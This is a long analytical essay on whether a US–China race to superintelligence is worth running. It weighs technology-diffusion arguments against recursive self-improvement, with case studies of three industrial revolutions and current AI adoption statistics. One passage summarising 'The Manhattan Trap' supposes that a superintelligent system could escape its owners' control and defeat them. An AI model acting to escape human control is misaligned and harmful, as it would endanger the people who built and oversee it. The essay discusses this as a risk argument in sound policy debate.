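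The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a fuller version of the argument a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades. They treat inventing AI methods, building useful products, and people and firms adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own speed limits. Because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, they say their argument for slow impact applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

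The diffusion argument holds under self-improvement only if AI cannot do much to speed up its own adoption. Suppose, for illustration, that AI research needs ten more years to produce a system that can run a factory, and factories then need twenty years to adopt it. If self-improving AI cuts the research time to one year, the total wait falls from thirty years to twenty-one, which is still long. But if the same AI also halves the adoption time, by redesigning factories and training their staff, the wait falls to eleven years.

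Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect this. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI has to learn it on the job, separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm. Some knowledge requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, which societies limit. Mistakes can also cause harm. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because engineers could not safely let them learn from large numbers of crashes. In medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

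*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander helped to write it. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long development of self-driving cars shows only that present AI needs far more examples than people do, and it sees no reason why future AI couldn't learn from fewer. A commenter who had taught people to ride motorcycles pointed out that beginners make the right movements without instruction, even when those movements are counterintuitive. People may start with abilities that evolution took a very long time to produce, in which case their quick learning is poor evidence of what an AI could learn from the same lessons. Even if AI learned faster, regulators and insurers would still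 want to see a safety record.

The two sides disagree about how much people already use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it. It concludes that the boldest users, not cautious institutions, set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project doubts that hours measure importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That objection is fair for a single important decision, such as a diagnosis, but less persuasive for national productivity, which depends on how much work AI does.

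Their better argument is that slow adoption in hospitals hardly matters to their scenario, which depends mainly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and already have skilled users, so they can use a new model at once. The OpenAI team's experience fits this, although the team was building a product and not doing AI research. The evidence about armed forces is thinner. The AI Futures writers cite $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025, but the contracts show only that the Pentagon wants AI and are little evidence that units can fight with it. The writers also acknowledge greater barriers in industry, where firms would have to build robots and refit factories. They answer that advanced AI would help with the engineering and the bureaucracy, which assumes that the intelligence explosion has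 already produced such AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need separate study. The AI Futures writers object that armed forces are central to any arms race and depend on models from civilian companies. The omission greatly limits what the essay can contribute to the debate about the race, because the essay gives reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would quickly become economic power but none to doubt that the lead could be used as a weapon.

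"AI as Normal Technology" is less firm about self-improvement than about adoption. It allows that self-improvement might bring "unbounded speedups in methods", but considers it more likely that AI will keep gradually taking on a larger share of AI research. It also raises the concern that the field herds around popular ideas, as when researchers neglected neural networks for decades. The AI Futures writers call self-improvement their key disagreement with the essay and expect the loop to begin within two to ten years. But they agree that there would be no sudden jump. They compare the process to Mount Everest, where every millimetre of the slope is close in height to the next but the whole is still very steep.

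That reply is sound, because "gradual" does not mean slow. AI's share of research could rise smoothly from a tenth to nearly all of it in three years or in thirty. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a response on LessWrong, makes the related point that AI's effects may be gradual at first, and that this would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Neither reply shows that the change will be fast. To settle that, we would need to know how quickly AI is taking over research and how much faster the research then goes, and we cannot learn either from the history of electrification.

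The two sides also disagree about how far self-improvement could go. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far surpass people who use AI tools in only a few real-world mental tasks. If they are right, a laboratory that fully automated its research would soon reach tasks where extra intelligence added little. The AI Futures writers see no reason for the limit to lie near human ability. They compare the idea to concluding from the fastest runner's speed of 25 miles per hour that nothing in the universe can go faster. The commenter who taught motorcycling pointed out that the AI Futures writers' own examples, including athletes and geniuses, do tend to level off. The commenter suggested that they could make a better case by showing that the limits on AI, such as the number of transistors that fit in a building, are much further away.

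### Superintelligence is far off

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), the American military technology analysts Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that Washington should treat the AI race as a marathon and put rapid adoption ahead of the pursuit of AGI. Their proposals include AI training for public employees, new government computing systems and computing resources for university researchers. They say officials can do all this and still think about AGI, and that some of the same policies, such as better electricity infrastructure, would help bring it about.

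Horowitz and Kahn describe the race argument fairly, including its reliance on self-improvement, but most of their reply is about whether AGI is coming soon. They write that the best models still had many of the weaknesses they had in 2022, including shallow reasoning and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, looked to them like a normal advance. They add that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a useful concept" that month, after earlier comparing his company's work to the Manhattan Project.

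Only part of the essay makes a diffusion argument. Horowitz and Kahn write that even transformative models would depend on adoption, and they give electricity and the combustion engine as examples. They also cite industry surveys in which 88% of AI pilot projects never reach production, and a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that firms will scrap 40% of "agentic" AI deployments (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) by 2027. These figures show that many firms struggle to use AI, but not how quickly successful uses spread, since a company can abandon four pilots and adopt the fifth everywhere.

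These arguments are separate. If an AI laboratory showed tomorrow that its models could do all of its research, the points about shallow reasoning and GPT-5 would fail, as would the warning against "dashing for something that might not exist". The point about adoption would be unaffected, because firms would still have to reorganise. If superintelligence arrived, Horowitz and Kahn could no longer defend calling the race a delusion, but their case for adoption could still hold.

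Some of their statements about models are now out of date. In a July 2026 interview published in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book on DeepMind, described the change since 2022 as a move from a chatbot that "hallucinated nonstop" to models that can reason through mathematics and agents that carry out tasks on their own. In Lopopolo's project at OpenAI, GPT-5 generated the first code, and a single run of Codex often worked on one task for more than six hours. "Shallow reasoning" is therefore no longer a good description of the best models, and it was already doubtful in September 2025.

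The evidence on hallucination is mixed. Mallaby says it mostly stopped with GPT-4, which came out in 2023. If he is right, Horowitz and Kahn's comparison with 2022 was out of date when they made it. But this is one commentator's impression, and probably a generous one, since the AI Futures Project noted in 2025 that lawyers were still having to apologise for citing cases that an AI had invented.

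Horowitz and Kahn also wrote that models lack long-term memory and continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. That criticism has held up better. Models can now read a whole novel at once, as Mallaby says, but this does not mean they remember it the next day. Lopopolo reported in February 2026 that Codex could effectively use only what it could find in the material in front of it. His engineers therefore wrote down decisions they would otherwise have left in chat threads or their heads, so each new run could read them. This was a workable substitute for memory, and the agents still wrote the whole product.

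An argument based on what current models cannot do needs revising every year, unlike the claim that organisations change slowly. Models can now do some of the things they were said to be unable to do, but this does not prove that superintelligence is close, because a model could reason well and still be a poor AI researcher.

Ding also argues that predictions of AGI keep failing, and says he has consistently heard since 2017 that it is two years away. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and Ding asks why the company's newer paper moved the date to 2028. But a paper that describes the state of competition in 2028 does not necessarily predict that such AI will arrive that year. Repeated false alarms are a good reason to distrust the people who raise them, but they are much weaker evidence of how close the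 technology is.

Horowitz and Kahn add that researchers cannot agree on a definition of AGI, so nobody knows where the race ends. In a later essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor likewise call treating AGI as a milestone "seductive but misguided". This is a good objection to a policy of aiming for AGI. But the race argument depends on AI speeding up AI research, which could happen even if nobody could say when AGI had arrived.

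Some people who once accepted much of the race argument have also come to doubt that superintelligence will arrive soon. Eric Schmidt wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Wang, but according to Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, he later argued in the New York Times with Selina Xu that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI. Horowitz and Kahn cite his change of mind as a sign that enthusiasm was cooling. But a government that stops racing only because superintelligence is far off should start again as soon as it looks close, while one that believes adoption decides the outcome would not need to change course.

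If self-improvement is not near, the race argument fails for now. But diffusion theory gives almost no support to that premise, because someone could accept everything Ding says about dynamos and engineering schools and still expect superintelligence in two years.

### Leads do not last

The oldest objection is that technologies spread beyond the countries that invent them. Horowitz and Kahn point out that Nicolaus Otto built the modern combustion engine in Germany in 1876, but companies in many countries grew rich from cars. The American firm Ford became the most prominent early leader because of its production methods rather than its engines. Similarly, no inventor of electrical equipment captured the world market or stopped others from improving on the work. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, applies this conclusion to the present in its subtitle, which says that neither America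 nor China "can achieve true tech dominance".

Other critics reject the idea that the winner of the race would keep its lead permanently. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, identifies belief in a "permanent strategic advantage" as part of Washington's reasoning, and thinks that key elements of this story need closer examination. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest is not a race and is not worth running as one. A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) plans for a period in which both the United States and China have AGI, after earlier phases in which neither or only one does. The report treats being first as an advantage that a government might hold for a time and should prepare to lose.

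History supports this objection less than it seems to, because past technologies did little to improve themselves. A German firm with a head start on Otto's engine had to rely on its engineers to improve the design, and engineers elsewhere could study the same machine and work just as fast. Engineers have long used computers to design chips, but people still did most of the thinking. Under recursive self-improvement, the leader's AI would do the thinking, so a country with a better AI would improve it faster. Anyone who infers from electricity and cars that leads always fade is assuming that AI will not improve itself in this way.

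A short lag in a past technology does not prove that a lead in AI would be harmless. A rival eight months behind Otto would have had a slightly older engine, but if AI had started to improve itself, a rival eight months behind could have a much less capable system.

The objection doesn't depend on the historical comparison. A rival could steal a finished model, hire people who know how the leader trained it, or work out the method from published results. Technology also crosses borders through ordinary business. Ding notes that Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and he calls the idea of an all-American or all-Chinese AI system fanciful. If copying is quick enough, the follower can begin its own self-improvement from the leader's latest level, and the lead fades. This version of the objection holds even if AI improves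 itself, but its evidence has to come from laboratory security, chip supply and the measured gap between American and Chinese models.

An American company could also strengthen those protections by publishing fewer of its methods, guarding its models better and keeping the strongest ones for its own use. Narayanan and Kapoor mention recent signs that the industry is sharing less of its knowledge, which they list as something that could slow progress. But secrecy would also make the leader harder to copy, so it could slow AI research everywhere and still widen the leader's advantage.

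### The same premise supports a warning against racing

Some opponents of the race accept that superintelligence would be decisive, and fear it for that reason. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) adopt the assumptions of those who want to race, without arguing for them, and examine what would follow. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival.

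China might therefore attack an American project before it succeeded, as Hendrycks and colleagues also foresee. Katzke and Futerman think it might do so to save its nuclear deterrent, perhaps with hacking or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited. Losing control of the system would also endanger the country that built it, because a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could defeat its owner's too. If the owner did keep control, the few people in charge would gain so much power at home that liberal democracy might not survive. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely any of this is, but they argue that anyone convinced by the reason for racing should also be convinced by the dangers.

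Diffusion theory would undercut both sides of that claim. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence could be decisive only if military capability advanced very quickly and nuclear deterrents stopped working. Citing Ding and Allan Dafoe, they say that if AI instead spread gradually, as the technologies of the industrial revolution did, other states could develop and adopt it themselves and roughly keep up. The leader then could not disarm its rivals, and its rivals would have much less reason to attack. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, the risk of losing control would also fall, since they consider it highest when capabilities grow extremely fast.

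Showing that an early lead matters little therefore weakens both a reason to race and a reason to fear racing. The warning against racing still has some force, because the risk of war depends on what governments believe. Leaders in Beijing might attack an American project because they thought it would be decisive, even if Ding was right that it would not be. An academic rebuttal will not remove that danger while influential Americans keep promising dominance.

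Diffusion theory also makes it harder to apply Katzke and Futerman's remedy, which is for states to agree not to build superintelligence and to check on one another. They think inspectors could check compliance because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. If national power came mainly from AI in ordinary firms, there would be no separate project for inspectors to find. In Ding's view, tighter chip controls would be a practical obstacle too, because they would undermine cooperation with China, especially if governments later wanted to use features on the chips to verify an agreement.

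A critic can still argue both that racing is too dangerous if the first superintelligence would be decisive and that racing gains too little if it would not. This argument leaves out the case in between, where a lead is worth having but too small to start a war over. Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month lead roughly fits this case.

The middle case, in which superintelligence offers only a useful edge, could also make restraint harder. Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would prefer that neither side raced and races only because it expects the other to. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that a state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Holding back is the better choice whenever the state thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back too, so reliable inspections could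 prevent the race. In the middle case, racing alone is less likely to provoke an attack or end in a loss of control, so its payoff might rise from 2 to 4. Each state would then do better by racing whatever its rival did, which is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and inspections alone would no longer be enough to stop the race.

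## What three industrial revolutions show

Ding's claim that great powers gain more by spreading a technology than by inventing it rests mainly on three historical periods. *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021) compares his theory with leading-sector theory in Britain's rise from 1780 to 1840, the American and German challenge to Britain from 1870 to 1914, and Japan's challenge to the United States from 1960 to 2000. His 2024 book covers the same periods. Historians had already studied all three closely, so he worked mostly from their research and added newer data on output and technology use.

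### How Ding compared the theories

Three cases are too few for statistics, so Ding uses two methods common in political science. A *congruence test* compares what each theory predicts for a case with what happened. *Process tracing* checks whether the steps between a cause and its supposed effect took place, and in the right order. For example, an invention that few factories used before 1850 cannot explain why a country overtook its rivals in 1820.

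In each period, Ding checks the theories' opposing predictions about when the gains came, what gave the winner its advantage and how widely growth spread. He then asks whether the winning country's schools and training suited the pattern he found.

Two of Ding's cases are *typical*, because a burst of new technology came first and a change of economic leader followed. Japan is a *deviant* case, because it had the technology and many scholars expected it to overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding left out earlier changes of leader, such as the Dutch overtaking Portugal in the seventeenth century, because no comparable burst of technology preceded them. He also left out the Soviet Union, which did not lead in any of the key technologies of its time.

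Ding wants to know how a technological revolution changes the leading power when it does, so he needs cases where that happened. Choosing cases this way would be a serious mistake if he wanted to estimate how often it happens. He also chose periods that other scholars had used as evidence for leading-sector theory, so if the theory fails there, that should count heavily against it.

### Britain, 1780 to 1840

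Britain was the most productive large economy by the middle of the nineteenth century, but historians disagree about when it pulled ahead. The economist Walt Rostow, a founder of leading-sector theory, dated its take-off to the last two decades of the eighteenth century, when cotton was booming. Ding dates Britain's lead to after about 1815.

Most of his figures support the later date. Trend growth in British industrial output rose from 2% a year to a peak of 3.8% by 1825. Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital cannot explain, grew by 0.30% a year between 1780 and 1831 and by 0.75% a year over the next four decades.

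The comparison with rival countries is less certain. In 1760 the Dutch had about 35% more income per person than the British, and Britain first passed them in 1808. But the Netherlands was then a client kingdom of Napoleon, whose blockade of British goods was damaging Dutch trade. The Dutch figures before 1807 also cover only Holland, the richest province, so part of the apparent decline may come from the change in coverage. By 1840 British income per person was about 10% higher than Dutch and 75% higher than French.

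Ding also plays down an index by the economic historian Paul Bairoch that puts industrial output per person in 1800 at 16 for Britain and 9 for France. Ding says the gap is within the margin of error, which Bairoch put at 25% to 30%. But the two countries would be equal only if the British figure were about 30% too high and the French one about 30% too low. Britain was probably already ahead in industry by 1800, even if its greatest gains came later.

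If Ding's date is right, cotton grew too early to explain Britain's rise. New machines such as the spinning jenny set off a boom, and output grew about 23-fold between 1770 and 1815. Cotton rose from 1% of Britain's major exports in 1750 to nearly 40% in 1801. But its growth rate began to fall in the 1780s, decades before the national surge. Between 1800 and 1860, cotton accounted for 43% of the growth in exports but only 8% of the growth in national income. It was a leading sector, growing faster than industry as a whole until 1860, but it was too small to account for most of Britain's gain.

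The iron industry's growth rate kept rising until the 1840s, when it reached about 5.3% a year. Iron's share of British manufactured exports fell from 11% in the mid-1790s to 2% twenty years later, and Ding concludes that Britain gained mainly by using iron at home. Cheaper iron went into machine tools, which cut metal accurately enough to make machinery for textiles, printing, farming and food processing. The first precise tools, including John Wilkinson's boring mill of 1774, remained fairly crude until about 1815 but improved greatly over the next two decades. Mechanical engineering's share of British patents rose from 18% in the 1780s to 34% in the 1830s.

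Steam power, which most people associate with the Industrial Revolution, spread slowly. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, yet in 1800 Manchester, already a booming industrial town, had only about 32 steam engines. Textile mills had no reliable and economical high-pressure engines until the early 1840s. Britain also did not make large monopoly profits by selling engines abroad, since Watt's firm sold only 110 to foreign customers between 1775 and 1825. French firms had made 759 of the roughly 946 steam engines at work in France by 1833.

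Factories also took time to replace workshops. Textile firms had nearly 5,000 powered factories by the 1850s, but small workshops and home production still dominated the metal trades in the first decades of the nineteenth century. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) credits Britain's success to both mechanisation and the factory system. But in his thesis, Ding credits mechanisation and argues that the factory system had reached too few trades to matter much before the middle of the century.

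France lagged behind Britain in the first industrial revolution even though it was the world's leading scientific country until the 1830s and had better higher technical schools. French inventors produced the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically, and a cheaper way to make soda. But two French noblemen who toured Britain in 1786 admired its iron machinery and thought France was weakest in ironworking. Ding argues that Britain had more ordinary mechanics, and that they had closer links to its best engineers. France could therefore copy a famous machine quickly but struggled to get good machinery into ordinary workshops.

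Ding's argument that Britain did not dominate invention is weaker. By one count, Britain produced 44% of the major inventions between 1811 and 1849, twice the share of the second-place United States. Ding replies that such lists are subjective and that foreign engineers made many of the later improvements to steam engines. The count does leave out much useful work. But Britain led in both invention and adoption, so we can't tell from this case how well it would have done with adoption alone.

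### The United States, Britain and Germany, 1870 to 1914

In the second industrial revolution, different countries led in the new industries and in productivity. According to Ding's book, German firms made over 85% of the world's dyestuffs, the most profitable part of the new chemical industry. Germany did not overtake Britain in productivity, but the United States did. If monopoly profits from a new industry could make a country the economic leader, Germany should have done better.

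Ding attributes the American rise to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts. When a factory cuts each copy of a part to the same measurements, workers can assemble a gun or a sewing machine without filing the pieces to fit. Engineers who knew how to do this for one product could do it for many others. Ding reports that by 1907 American machine intensity, roughly the amount of machinery each worker used, was more than twice the British and German levels.

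American industry also had a growing supply of trained engineers, as the number of engineering schools rose from 6 in 1862 to 126 in 1917. This fits Ding's account of skill infrastructure, but the country was also growing richer and could afford more schools. To show that the schools caused the growth, he would need evidence that industries or regions with more engineers mechanised sooner.

In his book, Ding cites an estimate that "great inventions" such as electricity and the internal combustion engine supplied 29% of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1909. The remaining 71% suggests that growth was broad, but 29% is a large contribution from a handful of technologies. The estimate also does not show how much of the 71% came from machine tools.

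Chang Che, a writer for the New Yorker quoted on Princeton University Press' page for *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, says American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and automobiles. This is good evidence that the United States did not need a monopoly on invention. It is weaker evidence that invention didn't matter, because just under a third could still be the largest share among several competing countries.

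America's wealth in land and raw materials is another explanation. American factory workers were already more productive than British ones in the early 1800s, long before the period Ding studies. Some economic historians argue that natural resources encouraged American firms to use more machines, and that Britain mechanised more slowly because that suited its own resources. Before the First World War, Australia, with few people and plenty of land, had the highest output per hour of work. Ding excludes Australia because it was too small to be a great power, but its example suggests that resources could raise productivity a great deal without a lead in adopting technology.

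### How electricity reached the factory

Electricity is the best-known example of the delay between an invention and its economic effects. The following timeline draws on Ding's thesis and the work of economic historian Paul David.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1870s | The first dynamos, which generate electric current, come into industrial use |
| 1882 to 1884 | The United States, Germany, Britain and France open their first central power stations |
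| 1899 | Electric motors supply less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories |
| About 1920 | Electric motors supply about half of it |
| 1920s | Electricity gives a major boost to manufacturing productivity |

The delay was therefore about fifty years from the first industrial dynamo, or forty from the first power stations. Warren Devine, who studied how factories switched from steam to electric power, showed why it took so long. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried power down to each machine. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This saved little, because the shafts still wasted power and managers still had to put machines where the belts could reach them.

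Some firms then gave each group of machines its own motor, and later gave each machine one. Once every machine had a motor, a factory no longer needed overhead shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order workers used them and stop one without stopping the rest. They could also build on a single floor, where heavy materials were easier to move. Most of the gain came from this redesign, which made more sense in a new factory than in an old one that still worked well. Firms also needed cheap power from utilities, which became available once the utilities installed steam turbines in large power stations.

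All the leading countries obtained the basic electrical technology at about the same time. Their first electric trams came within nine years of one another, and their first three-phase power systems, which made long-distance transmission practical, within eight. They differed in how widely they used the technology. In 1900 the United States had ten times as many miles of electric tramway as Germany, which came second, and by 1913 it had more than twice Germany's capacity to generate alternating current. These are national totals, but America's population was less than twice Germany's, so population alone cannot explain the gap in tramways.

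Invention still helped adoption. The historians Robert Fox and Anna Guagnini found that countries whose firms pioneered electrical engineering could more easily introduce electric power on a large scale, partly because engineers learned on the job and passed their knowledge to university laboratories. A government that wanted electricity in every factory would therefore have had good reason to support its electrical inventors too.

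Electrification is good evidence that a general-purpose technology takes a long time to bring its benefits, but it cannot explain why the United States first overtook Britain. Ding concludes that electricity and chemicals were still spreading too slowly at the turn of the twentieth century to account for most of America's rise, so he turns to machine tools. Electricity may have helped the country stay ahead afterwards.

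### Japan and the United States, 1960 to 2000

By the 1980s Japan led the world in consumer electronics and in important kinds of computer chip. Robert Gilpin wrote in 1996 that many American and European observers feared Japan would monopolise the main technologies of a third industrial revolution. According to leading-sector theory, Japan should have taken over as economic leader. Instead, Ding's book reports, its total factor productivity growth fell from 2.4% a year in the boom that ended in 1991 to 0.2% a year over the rest of the 1990s.

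Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because American firms made wider use of computers. American universities trained more people in computing, and the skills spread beyond the electronics industry. Victor Seow, summarising the book in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, writes that computers did not change Japanese services enough to raise productivity across the country. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity gains from computers became clear only in the 1990s.

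Japan's case shows that leadership in chips and electronics was not enough to overtake the United States. It is much weaker evidence that Japan failed because computers spread too slowly. Ding acknowledges that there are "countless explanations" for a power transition that did not happen. Japan's share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, leaving its banks with bad loans that held back the economy for years.

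Kang prefers a political explanation for Japan's slow growth to a technological one. After inflation, Japan's output rose from $4.7 trillion in 1990 to $6.2 trillion in 2019, less than 1% a year. He calculates that it would have reached about $11 trillion if it had grown by 3% a year, and blames the shortfall on the country's complacency and refusal to carry out economic reforms. A government that resists reform may also make it harder for firms to adopt computers, so Kang and Ding could both be partly right.

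A defender of leading-sector theory can also argue that Japan dominated the wrong products and the United States led in a different new sector. Intel made the processors for most personal computers and Microsoft supplied their operating system, and both earned large profits that were hard for rivals to take away. Political scientists have called this arrangement "Wintelism", from Windows and Intel. Ding needs to show that the gains from using computers in shops, banks and offices were much larger than the profits of the companies that supplied them. The breadth of the American productivity boom suggests that they were, but American firms were ahead in supplying computers as well as using them.

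### How much three cases can prove

Scholars disagree about which technologies count as general-purpose. Ding cites a review of eleven studies that together listed 26 such technologies but agreed only on steam, electricity and information technology. Leading-sector theory has a similar problem. Ding found 15 different leading sectors from these three periods in five important works, and only cotton textiles and chemicals appeared in all five.

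The disagreement matters because Ding's explanation for the first two power transitions relies on technologies outside the agreed three. He concludes that steam came too late to explain Britain's rise and electricity too late to explain America's, and credits iron machinery and machine tools instead. For Britain, he tested three candidates (mechanisation, steam and the factory system) and counted his theory as supported if at least one fitted the evidence. He tested leading-sector theory the same way, also with three candidates, and it did worse. But having more candidates makes it easier for a theory to find one that grew at the right time.

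Ding tries to avoid choosing technologies to suit his theory. He uses a fixed definition, checks his choices against patent data, and excludes the car because it has many users but few uses. He also admits that some of his tests are open to interpretation, such as whether an effect came "early" or "late". He uses 1815 as a rough dividing line, and choosing another year would change how well each theory fits.

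These precautions do not answer Drezner's objection that the theory works only in retrospect. Someone in 1800 who fully understood Ding's theory would probably have expected steam to decide the next half-century, and would have been wrong. AI may be a general-purpose technology and still affect the next power transition less than something that now looks less important.

Economic historians also disagree about how broad Britain's growth was, which is one of the main points on which Ding's theory differs from its rival. Nick Crafts and Knick Harley, whose research helped lower estimates of cotton's importance, argued that productivity growth was concentrated in a few modernising industries. Peter Temin used trade records to argue that Britain became better at making a wide range of goods. Ding's theory fits Temin's reading well but Crafts and Harley's badly, even though Ding relies on Crafts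 and Harley's figures for cotton and steam.

Another economic historian, Alexander Field, criticised the idea of general-purpose technologies, partly because some inventions with a single use have had enormous effects. His examples include the cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from seeds, and the Haber-Bosch process, which made ammonia for fertiliser. Ding answers that such inventions solve a problem completely as soon as they appear, so all advanced countries adopt them easily and gain about equally. This is plausible for fertiliser in peacetime, but it depends on the inventor letting others have the technology.

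In both typical cases, war, trade, natural resources and other factors besides technology affected the outcome. Ding does not claim to separate the effect of technology from all of these. The cases give him fairly good reasons to prefer his theory to leading-sector theory, but they cannot show how much of any country's success came from adopting technology better than its rivals.

### What the cases can test about AI

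Ding believes his findings hold whenever great powers face a technological revolution, which would include AI. But people did the research behind every technology in his cases. Machine tools came closest to improving themselves, since a more accurate lathe can help make an even more accurate one, though engineers still had to design it. So the cases cannot test the race argument's second premise, about self-improvement.

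The three cases test part of the third premise, that a lead in technology quickly becomes economic power. Germany's lead in dyestuffs and Japan's strength in electronics did not make either country the economic leader, and the United States overtook Britain without dominating invention. Anyone who expects the first country with superintelligence to become much richer within a few years needs to explain why its firms would reorganise faster than firms did around electric motors. The cases do not test the faster military path to power, because Ding studied productivity.

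The cases also bear on the fourth premise, that rivals cannot keep up. Britain could not stop France from building Watt's engine, and four countries opened power stations within three years of one another. Any country with good engineers and enough money could build these technologies. AI could be harder to copy if chips stay scarce and laboratories keep their models secret.

Ding limits his theory to great powers "at the technological frontier", meaning countries that can already compete in making the new technology. He says catching up may work differently, and that explanations based on innovation account well for why countries at the frontier pull away from those behind it. If AI research began to speed itself up in only one country, its rival might no longer be at the frontier, in which case Ding's theory would not apply. He does not say how far behind a country must be before the theory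 stops applying.

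## What adoption statistics show, from past technologies to AI

To go beyond his three historical periods, Ding's book also uses statistics to test whether countries with stronger training in software engineering have used computers more widely. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen explain that the historical chapters trace the mechanism inside particular countries, while the statistical chapter tests whether it holds across a wider range of them.

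Computers make a good test because scholars agree that information technology is general-purpose, and software engineers fit it to each industry's needs. Even Drezner accepts that the book's quantitative evidence strengthens its thesis. But skills and computers could go together for other reasons. Rich countries can afford more of both, and a country whose firms buy many computers gives its students a reason to learn programming. Comparing countries with similar incomes deals with the first problem. Dealing with the second requires evidence that universities expanded their courses before firms bought the machines. Even a solid average across many countries would not show how much skills matter between two leaders such as the United States and China.

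### How long technologies have taken to spread

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries to measure the delay between invention and adoption. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied widely between countries and technologies, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

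The 45-year average is a poor forecast for a great power because most of the 166 countries were far from the technological frontier, whereas the leading industrial countries opened their first power stations almost together. The average is more useful as evidence of a trend toward faster adoption. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year, which halves a gap in roughly 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Anyone who expects AI to spread as slowly as the dynamo is therefore ignoring a well-documented acceleration.

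That acceleration applies much more clearly to a technology's arrival than to how heavily a country goes on to use it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, measured the two separately. A later version, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), covers 25 technologies and 139 countries. Its method relies on the fact that a technology's adoption curve has nearly the same shape everywhere, so a simplified form of the model can describe a country's use of a technology in year *t* as

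*u(t) = a + f(t − D)*

Here *f* is the curve that all countries share. *D* is the adoption lag, which shifts the curve to the right, and *a* is the intensity of use, which moves it up or down. Two countries that adopt tractors in the same year have the same *D*, but if one buys far more of them per farm, its *a* is higher and the gap between their curves never closes.

Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in how long they took to adopt new technologies but widened in how much they used them. This resembles Ding's claim that the lasting differences between countries are in how intensively they use technology. But Comin and Mestieri compare rich countries with poor ones, and the 2022 version of their paper attributes low use to barriers to adoption and to distortions in particular industries, such as policies that steer money to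 the wrong firms. Their findings support Ding's emphasis on intensive use more than his view that engineering skills are its main cause.

Comin and colleagues also found that countries rank very similarly in adoption from one technology to the next. If a country uses railways heavily for its time, it will probably use telephones heavily too. This suggests that lasting features of a country matter more than luck with a particular invention. Skill infrastructure could be one such feature, but so could wealth.

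### How many American firms use AI

The best official figures on AI adoption come from a survey that the US Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It asks whether a firm used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. Between 17% and 20% of firms did so from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025, 21.8% for late July 2026 and 24.6% for early October. If the share kept rising at that pace, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029.

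Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI quite well, at least over six months. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and a note from the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the rate at the end of June matched. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that in the winter of 2025–26 firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, which is almost exactly what happened. The accuracy of these forecasts is slight evidence against the idea that better models cause sudden jumps in business use, although the data cover less than two years and could easily not include one.

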